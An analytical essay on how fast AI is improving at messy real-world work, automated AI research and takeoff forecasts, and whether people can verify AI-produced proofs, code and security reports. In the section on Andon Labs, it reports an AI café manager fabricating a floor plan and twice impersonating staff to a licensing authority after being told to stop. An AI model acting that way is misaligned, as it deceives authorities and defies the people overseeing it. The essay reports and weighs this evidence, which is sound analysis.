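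That human figure is an estimate, and the game has an odd winning strategy, which is to talk suppliers into giving away stock almost for free and sell only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Some newer models scored lower because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, which is a disadvantage in the simulation, so a low score can reflect ethical training instead of incompetence. Still, Wiblin thinks the main problem is that the models never try to work out how to make money in the game, as any sensible person would.

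The AI Village gives models real-world projects. The models have raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and held an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. A keen volunteer could have done most of this in a few weekends. Earlier models lost track of their tasks, and current ones plan for too long.

The company Andon Labs let AI manage two real businesses, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's manager, an AI called Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put seats outside. But it made up the floor plan for that application and ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no way to cook them. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol license. When it was told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

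In two months the café took in $10,378, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. If it had no other income, it spent about $2.50 for every dollar it earned, although some of that may have been opening costs. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its AI manager handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic planning.

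No human manager ran the same café for comparison, and most new cafés close within a few years, so losing money in the first two months is weak evidence that AI is worse than an ordinary owner. Mona's conduct is stronger evidence, because a human employee who twice impersonated a colleague to a licensing authority would probably have been fired within those two months.

### Judging research proposals

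Research managers spend much of their time deciding which ideas deserve money and staff. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models make such choices in *TASTE*, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the proposal that experts favored 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reported a November rerun with newer models, in which two scored near chance and one scored below it.

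With only 92 pairs, even the 60% is uncertain. Random guessing would score at least that well about 4% of the time, and testing several models makes it more likely that at least one does so by chance. The gap between the models and people is too large for luck to explain as easily.

The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Nobody yet knows which of these proposals would have led to good research. A model with better judgment than the experts would sometimes disagree with them and lose points for it. I doubt that explains scores near chance, though, because such a model should still agree with the experts about the clearly weak proposals.

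### Is the gap closing?

Everyone in this debate accepts that AI is better at clean work than at messy work. They disagree about whether AI is improving at messy work at the same rate, will improve at it later, or can't master it with current methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI's ability must double six more times to match experts in every field at clean work, and ten times at messy work. If its ability at clean work doubles every four months, it will match experts there in December 2028.

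| What happens to messy work | When AI matches experts at it |
|---|---|
| Ability doubles every four months, as in clean work | April 2030 |
| Ability doubles every eight months | August 2033 |
| No progress until a new method arrives in December 2030, then a doubling every four months | April 2034 |
| Current methods stall and nobody finds a better one | No date |

Messy work pushes the date for AGI back by 16 months if the rates are equal, and by about five years in the second and third cases. The date for an automated coder would move much less, because so much of programming is clean.

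Progress on messy work affects some AGI forecasts more than others. Under the expert panel LEAP's definition, a single desk occupation could delay the date if messy tasks make up more than a tenth of its work. Slow progress on such tasks would barely affect the Metaculus date, because none of that question's conditions involves messy work.

The evidence for equal rates is stronger than the cafés suggest. Balances in Vending-Bench 2 grew tenfold in a year, and at that pace models would reach $60,000 around spring 2027. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about sixfold. All-or-nothing scores can also stay low and then rise quickly. In the example with 20 requirements, raising the success rate on each requirement from 84% to 97% would lift the overall score from 3% to 54%.

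But these are the easiest of the messy tests to score, which probably makes them easier to train for too. On TASTE, which has no easy way to score answers, newer models did no better than older ones. Wiblin thinks one of the most important open questions in forecasting is how fast models are improving at messy work compared with easily scored work, and says no existing test can settle it. Nobody knows how to compare a 20% improvement in mathematics with a 10% improvement in management. If the Andon Labs businesses began to make a profit and compete with businesses run by people, Wiblin would take that as a sign that AGI was close.

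Present evidence suggests that models are improving quickly at some messy work, and that judging what is worth doing is the part they are most likely to learn late. The possibility that they will never learn it with current methods has the least support, because models once lost track of projects altogether and now finish parts of them, though badly.

### Why a benchmark win doesn't hand over the job

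Benchmarks favor the work that AI does best because they need problems whose answers somebody can check. Chandra and colleagues found such problems plentiful in quantum field theory but harder to write in some other parts of physics. Tests of professional work have the same bias, so they are more likely to include an accountant's tax calculation than a conversation to calm a client upset about the bill.

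A benchmark also measures only the work done after someone has decided what to do. If calculation takes up 30% of a physicist's time and AI makes it instant, the physicist finishes a project about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work remains, including noticing when a calculation was the wrong one to do.

Average scores don't show how much the worst failures cost. Suppose an AI saves a firm $100 on each of 1,000 tasks but makes one mistake that costs $200,000. It has lost the firm $100,000 overall, despite succeeding 99.9% of the time. People make expensive mistakes too, but employers know from long experience which mistakes an accountant or a café manager is likely to make, and they are less familiar with AI's. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 physics problems that would challenge most physicists, but it declared two others impossible that it could solve with web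 access. Its success on the other problems would have given a physicist little reason to doubt it on those two.

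## Could AI research done by AI speed up progress?

AI research involves a lot of programming, running experiments and comparing scores, which is the kind of clearly defined work that AI does best. Companies can therefore use each model to help build the next. If each better model does more of the research, the next one arrives sooner and can do even more. I. J. Good described this kind of loop in 1965.

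The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says that no system can do this yet and that it isn't inevitable. A weaker feedback loop already exists, because AI companies use their own models every day. People disagree about whether this loop will keep accelerating progress or only speed it up temporarily.

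### The growth model

Better AI adds research labor, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists describe the balance with one number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

software quality = (cumulative research effort)^r

Software quality here means how much AI work a company gets out of a fixed set of chips. Suppose AI already does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. The time each doubling takes follows in three steps:

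1. Each doubling of software quality needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it.
2. The doubling before it also doubled the AI labor available, because the same chips now do twice as much work.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% more time, and the acceleration fades. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

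| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 12 years 4 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3 years 2 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times as long | 1 year 8 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good, so even the slowest row represents a lot of progress. In the rows with r above 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, which is impossible, so r would have to fall as the software approached whatever limits physics and mathematics set.

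### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI able to automate AI research could set off a runaway loop even if nobody built more chips. They base this on how much past research effort has improved algorithms, which suggests that r could be above 1. In another 2025 paper, for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate r at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r were 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and if r were 3.6, about 40% less time. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and higher for some other kinds of software.

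These estimates are uncertain partly because nobody has a good record of research effort. Analysts can count researchers, but over the same years the companies were also buying more chips for experiments. If an analyst credits the researchers with progress that came from the extra chips, the estimate of r is too high. Progress in algorithms is also hard to measure, because it depends heavily on the task.

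The best guess is so close to 1 that even a modest error could mean progress slows down instead of exploding. I would take the estimates to show that a runaway loop is possible, but not that it is likely.

### Training runs and unautomated steps

The simple model assumes that a better algorithm helps immediately. In practice, a company usually has to train a new AI model to get most of the benefit, and training can take months. In the row for r = 1.2, the seventh doubling takes three months, so a three-month training run would begin to slow the loop.

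Eth and Davidson think there are ways around this. For example, if algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, but it gives up the more capable model that a full-length run would have produced. When Lifland and colleagues added training time to their forecasting model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs (rises from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) became less likely.

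The work that AI can't do is a larger brake for now. Suppose AI makes 60% of research work ten times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.2

Even if AI did 60% of the work instantly, research would go only 2.5 times as fast overall. But if AI could do 90% of the work ten times as fast, research would go 5.3 times as fast. The last steps to automate therefore matter most, and progress could jump when AI learns to do them.

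Deciding what to work on may be one of those steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that high-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what its coding agents wrote. Anthropic has tested a smaller research decision, which is choosing what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice matched human judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Models have improved more slowly at choosing between whole research proposals, and the newest models scored near chance.

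### Can AI labor make up for scarce chips?

Researchers test most ideas by training models, so a company with a million AI researchers and no more chips than before would soon have a long queue of experiments. Chips are already scarce at OpenAI. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers made up about 85% of that drop by using the freed chips for other models, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

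The dispute is about how much additional thinking can replace experiments. Researchers might choose their experiments better, run them on small models, or find bugs before wasting a run. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and nobody can find out which without a large experiment.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, favors a formula in which labor can always make up for a shortage of chips, though less and less efficiently:

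pace of research = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. The main alternative is a formula with a ceiling, like the one that gave a maximum speedup of 32 with unlimited researchers and fixed computing. Multiplying only the labor gives these results:

| Research labor | Pace under Greenblatt's formula | Pace under the formula with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times today's | 2.1x | 1.9x |
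| 10 times | 3.5x | 2.8x |
| 100 times | 13x | 6x |
| 1,000 times | 45x | 10x |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32x |

The formulas give nearly the same result at four times today's labor, so AI companies' experience so far can't show which is right. Greenblatt trusts the first formula only for increases of less than about 30 times, and considers exponents on labor from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

Attempts to measure whether labor can replace compute have given contradictory answers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies. They found that labor could easily replace compute in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the largest experiments.

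With fixed chips and an exponent of 0.55, doubling the AI labor multiplies research effort by only 1.46. Each doubling of software quality would then take 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress would accelerate only if r were above about 1.8. More efficient algorithms would reduce this slowdown by letting the same chips run more experiments, and an estimate of r that already accounts for scarce chips doesn't need to be corrected for them again. Still, a critic who accepts an r of 1.2 can reasonably doubt that it leads to an explosion.

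### What OpenAI has measured

In October 2025 Sam Altman set goals for OpenAI to build an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September that it had met the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

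That goal was easier than it sounds, because its definition allows human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

A second OpenAI report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish delegated tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

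| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could finish at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which agrees with the trend METR found on a separate set of tasks.

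Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which mostly means noticing when a measurement looks wrong. They succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. That code has to run quickly and reliably on thousands of chips, and a small mistake can prevent that.

These rates can be biased in either direction because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The figures understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks the agents fail at. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably most common in messy work.

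OpenAI also measured how much its researchers use agents, which is easier to count but is weaker evidence of results. In mid-August, its research organization ran 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full workday, so eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* is right that the figure doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace.

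At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents was worth more than $600 a day in August. By the November report it was $2,400, and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Emberson found a similar pace of growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The median quadrupled in about two months, and nothing else OpenAI measured rose nearly that fast, which suggests that results did not keep up with spending.

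A more convincing sign is that OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for less technical help. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had more chips.

### Anthropic's 26%

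Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude looked into how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role in it from none to full autonomy.

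By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but had full autonomy in none of it.

Claude models did the grading, so a shared tendency to overrate AI's part would affect the whole result. The written records may also leave out decisions people made in conversation. The rise from under 1% to 26% probably exaggerates the change in ability too, because it counts only tasks that AI leads, not those where it collaborates. If AI was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have added them all to the count.

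The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower, because someone has to supervise it.

### How much faster does AI make its users?

Experiments that compare work done with and without AI avoid many of these problems. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84x. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterward they believed it had saved 20%.

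The slowdown result is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The participants' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, since many later estimates of how much AI helps depend on people's impressions.

METR's next study, in February 2026, found uplifts between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks these are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, presumably because they would have had to do some tasks without it. The people who benefit most become harder to recruit as the tools improve.

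Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in April 2026. The news site tokenfeed reports that a survey of 130 employees put the boost at 4x, and that Anthropic believes the true figure is somewhat lower. The company also concedes that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that AI was helping as much as if every employee worked four times as fast, in meetings and while thinking as well as while coding. Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess was 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. Anthropic published almost nothing about how it worded the question, and people could have understood "4x" in several ways:

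- The same staff without AI would have to work four times as fast to be as useful.
- The company would need four times as many staff without AI, which is worth less because extra people get in each other's way.
- This week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, even if nobody would have bothered with half of it.
- AI did three-quarters of the work.

The disagreement affects forecasts. If the 4x figure were correct in the first item's demanding sense, Greenblatt's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder would move from four years to 1.3 years away.

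### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a true 4x speedup of the staff wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, with no extra chips for experiments, it would make research on algorithms about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect:

overall progress = ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

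At the 1.55x staff speedup that Greenblatt guesses, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a staff speedup of about 5.3x under this formula and about 8x under the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x if it observed 4x. Greenblatt is very skeptical of that estimate, and under the formula, progress would be more than five times as fast at 40x.

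The usual measures of AI's effect on research can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and half on meetings, reading and choosing experiments. AI makes the coding four times as fast, so a week's work now takes 25 hours. The AI also writes longer programs than the researcher would have, with extra tests and charts.

| What someone measures | Result |
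|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5x |
| The researcher's answer when asked about AI's help, thinking mainly of coding | 4x |
| Useful work finished in a week | 1.6x |
| The company's overall progress, if all its researchers are like this one | 1.2x |

The 5x figure for lines of code is an assumption, but the other figures follow from the example and Greenblatt's formula. A company could report fivefold productivity while its models improve only 20% faster, without anyone lying or making a gross error.

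METR's study of Anthropic is valuable because METR tried to measure overall progress directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speedup falls from 1.9x to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

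If METR is right that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that would require staff to be about 3.7 times as fast as without AI, while the 1.4 figure implies only about 2 times. The 3.7 estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in April, and the 2 estimate is closer to Greenblatt's guess, though the models had improved since then. METR's evidence therefore makes a large uplift more believable but doesn't prove it.

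According to Globaia's summary, METR found that most of the speedup came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This weakens the case that scarce chips will immediately halt the acceleration. But bottlenecks tend to appear only once everything else has sped up, and most of METR's data concern tasks with clear answers.

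Anthropic's safety policy commits it to treating "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as a warning sign. The threshold is crossed when the company's models improve twice as fast as they ever did before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

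By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. METR's estimate is so close to 2, and so uncertain, that either view is defensible.

### From an automated coder to superintelligence

At first, an automated coder would do only part of AI research, and people would do the rest. If that part is 60% of the work and becomes almost instant, research goes about 2.5 times as fast. Five years of progress would then take two, unless a lack of chips slows it down. It would take even less time if AI learned to do the remaining work too, so forecasts of how quickly AI will advance depend largely on how soon it can choose good research directions.

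| Forecast | From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (2025) | AI better than the best human coders | Superintelligence | About nine months |
| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | Automated coder | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About a year |
| Greenblatt (2026) | Automated coder | AI that matches human AI researchers | About a year |
| Davidson (2023) | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could do all of them | About three years |

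Only the first of these forecasts extends to superintelligence. Greenblatt's one-year forecast covers the smallest step, so it implies a slower takeoff than the same figure from Kokotajlo. Davidson's interval begins well before an automated coder exists. In his model, AI's help with research shortens the interval to about three years, from eight in the simple version.

Davidson and Houlden later estimated how much the loop might speed up progress once AI has fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A threefold speedup would be enormous by ordinary standards, but still far from producing superintelligence overnight.

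The shortest estimate extends the 1.9x acceleration METR measured at Anthropic. Cotra finds that if this acceleration compounds, superintelligence arrives within a year, and calls this the naive extrapolation. It assumes that the 1.9x figure is right, that AI caused most of the acceleration, and that the feedback loop will be at least as strong when the remaining work is what AI does worst. I think the last assumption is the weakest, because models are still bad at judging research proposals.

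Expert panels expect much slower progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP questions to gauge indirectly whether forecasters think AI-driven research could cause an explosion in AI's abilities. For example, the median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee at the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in 2025. If AI were doing most of those companies' research by then, a 40% rise would be surprisingly small.

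The median expert also gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. This forecast suggests that what a few people can do with AI would change remarkably, but gradually, over several years. The panel answered almost a year before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

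## Can people check and absorb what machines produce?

Whether people can keep up with AI depends on how fast results arrive and how fast people can verify, understand and use them. Producing results now takes very little computing. The average result in OpenAI's October release of mathematics took as much as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A mathematician may take weeks to review a single paper for a journal.

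Suppose a journal's reviewers can clear 120 papers a month. Papers arrive at a rate of 100 a month at first, and that rate doubles every six months. Arrivals pass the reviewers' capacity after:

6 months × log₂(120 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.6 months

That is about seven weeks, and the queue then grows quickly.

| Time since the start | Papers arriving per month | Papers waiting | Wait for a new paper |
|---|---|---|---|
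| 6 months | 200 | 160 | 6 weeks |
| 12 months | 400 | 1,170 | 10 months |
| 18 months | 800 | 3,900 | 2 years 9 months |
| 24 months | 1,600 | 10,100 | 7 years |

Doubling the number of reviewers would delay the point where they fall behind by only six months, the time arrivals take to double. Making every reviewer ten times as fast would delay it by 20 months. To avoid a queue permanently, reviewing has to speed up as fast as writing does. But real arrivals will stop doubling at some point, so a large one-time improvement could be enough if that happens soon.

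### Proofs and conference papers

Leech and colleagues counted 722 papers in the October release. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. If an expert needed a 40-hour week to check each paper, checking them all would take that expert over 14 working years.

*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) puts the number of research mathematicians at American universities at roughly 8,000. If they split the checking evenly, each would spend less than four hours on it, but few of them know any one specialty well enough to check a paper in it. Even if every paper went to someone qualified to check it, a release of this size every week would take up about a tenth of their working time.

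The papers also depend on each other. One 62-page paper, on whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release, which a careful reader would have to check first. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, according to Signal Desk's *Mathematicians will need years to make sense of OpenAI’s latest drop* (2026).

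Conferences receive papers more regularly, so the growth is easier to measure there. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and its public list shows 1,665.

| Conference | Field | Submissions for 2027 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | Algorithms | 1.5 times as many |
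| ITCS | Theoretical computer science | 1.7 times as many |
| STOC | Theoretical computer science | 2.1 times as many |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 3 times as many (60,000) |

ICLR's growth amounts to doubling about every seven and a half months, not much slower than in the journal example. STOC's program committee has 99 members. If every paper gets three reviews, each member is responsible for about 50 reviews, compared with 24 for 800 papers, although outside reviewers do some of them.

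Volume is only part of what worries the committee. AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem or knowing why anyone cares about it. Such an author can't answer questions at the conference or say what to try next. STOC therefore adopted experimental rules for 2027:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names and are public.
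- Authors must disclose any substantial use of AI.
- An author must appear in a 20–30 minute video explaining the work.

The video instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This is harsh on good mathematicians who speak badly, but a correct paper used to be decent evidence that its authors understood the subject, and the committee needs a replacement for that evidence.

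#### The next generation of reviewers

Only people with years of training can check a specialized proof, so a field that loses its students will have fewer reviewers later. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that three MIT graduate students surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 universities. Nearly 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the speed of AI was draining their motivation. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 76.3% expect an academic job to be harder to get.

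The survey doesn't fully support the line above it in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), "This is what a dying field looks like". The question asked whether the probability of staying had changed, so a drop from 90% to 85% counts the same as a drop from 90% to 20%. The survey also began as a questionnaire for a letter to the department about problems with AI, and people upset about AI were probably keener to answer. On the other hand, the answers came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

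In the journal example, losing even one reviewer in six would use up all the spare capacity on the first day.

### Security flaws, code and experiments

Finding a security flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Anthropic has used its Claude Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Volunteers maintain many of them. By May, the company had reported 530 serious flaws and the maintainers had patched 75, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

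The backlog has since grown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more listed as reported to maintainers, or about 22 open reports for every fix.

The ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, according to eWeek. An even split of the 4,866 reports among 1,000 projects would give each project about five, or ten weeks of work, though some projects actually get far more than others.

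Maintainers also spend time on reports that don't lead to a fix. In an earlier count, VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate reports in the ledger than fixed flaws, and questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real. The count doesn't refute that claim, because a duplicate can still describe a real flaw, but somebody has to read each report. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

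Companies with paid security teams seem to be coping better. Anthropic reports that a recent release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

Ordinary programming has a similar problem. In most software companies, a second engineer reads each change before it goes into the product. Anthropic told investors that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). An engineer who spent a tenth of the week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need four and a half weeks to read 45 times as much at the same speed. So the company's engineers must read most code less closely or leave much of the reading to AI. The figure doesn't show how many more mistakes get through as a result.

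In the natural sciences, the backlog is in testing. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science: Early Insights*, 2026). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

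A growing backlog can be useful because it gives scientists more ideas to choose from. Suppose a laboratory can run four experiments a month, and one idea in ten is right. With four ideas a month, it makes 0.4 discoveries on average. If AI raises that to 40 ideas, four of them are right, and a laboratory that could pick them out would make four discoveries a month. If it picked at random, it would still average 0.4. The value of the extra ideas therefore depends entirely on how well someone can choose between them. When the newest models had to choose between two AI safety proposals, they did about as well as chance.

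### Certain, but not understood

A computer can now confirm that a proof is correct long before any person understands it. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking, and it works equally well on tedious and beautiful arguments.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages every working day, reading one would take 20 years. Torres also lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier about any proof of this kind:

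1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checks that finished without errors the day after the announcement. To guard against a kernel bug, Rubinstein also ran a second kernel that other programmers had written independently. It accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems.

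Explaining the proof is taking much longer. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. The November 22 draft was 265 pages long and derived the Riemann hypothesis from 13 other statements, none of which it fully proved.

#### What is lost?

Someone who only needs to use a theorem loses nothing by not understanding its proof. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, the many results that mathematicians have proved by assuming it would hold even if no one could follow the machine's proof.

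Some mathematicians go further and say that truth is the whole point of the subject. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) reasons that this view implies society should divide its mathematics budget according to who or what produces the most truth. Aougab rejects it, arguing that mathematics is by definition a human practice. But that definition won't persuade anyone who funds mathematics to get theorems.

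Aaronson cares about understanding for a more practical reason. He expects the October results to become useful once mathematicians grasp the ideas, but concedes that people could leave that work to AI too.

One mathematician's reaction to the release supports both sides. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite technique, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a few unexpected places, then found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. Sauer could appreciate this within two days after years of working with the technique, and may now see further uses for it, but the AI had applied it to both problems without Sauer's help.

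Braverman's concern is broader. Even if machines do most of the thinking, people still have to supervise them, and a society needs many mathematically trained people in government and industry who can do that without simply trusting the output. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, similarly want mathematicians to stop competing with machines to produce theorems and focus on preserving people's ability to understand them. This is the better argument for human understanding, because it still applies if AI becomes better than people at using its own ideas. But it doesn't require people to understand every proof, since a society could keep that ability by studying a fraction of the proofs AI now produces.

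### What could help

#### Machine-checked proofs

Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be very slow. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a large group of mathematicians took from December 2020 to July 2022 to check an argument by Peter Scholze. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026), AI agents translated a 145-page paper in about 36 hours, using subscriptions that cost $200 a month each. The two arguments may not be equally difficult, but the drop from 19 months to a day and a half is too large for that to explain.

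A Lean proof also makes it easier for large groups to work together. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that people can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that each piece is correct.

The main limitation is Buzzard's first question. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that Lean can't confirm that a statement means what its author thinks it means. For example, a theorem about every even number might be mistranslated so that the Lean version covers only even numbers that are also odd. No such numbers exist, so the Lean version is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it that does nothing to prove the original theorem. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the October release, nobody had yet confirmed that its Lean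 statements matched the original problems.

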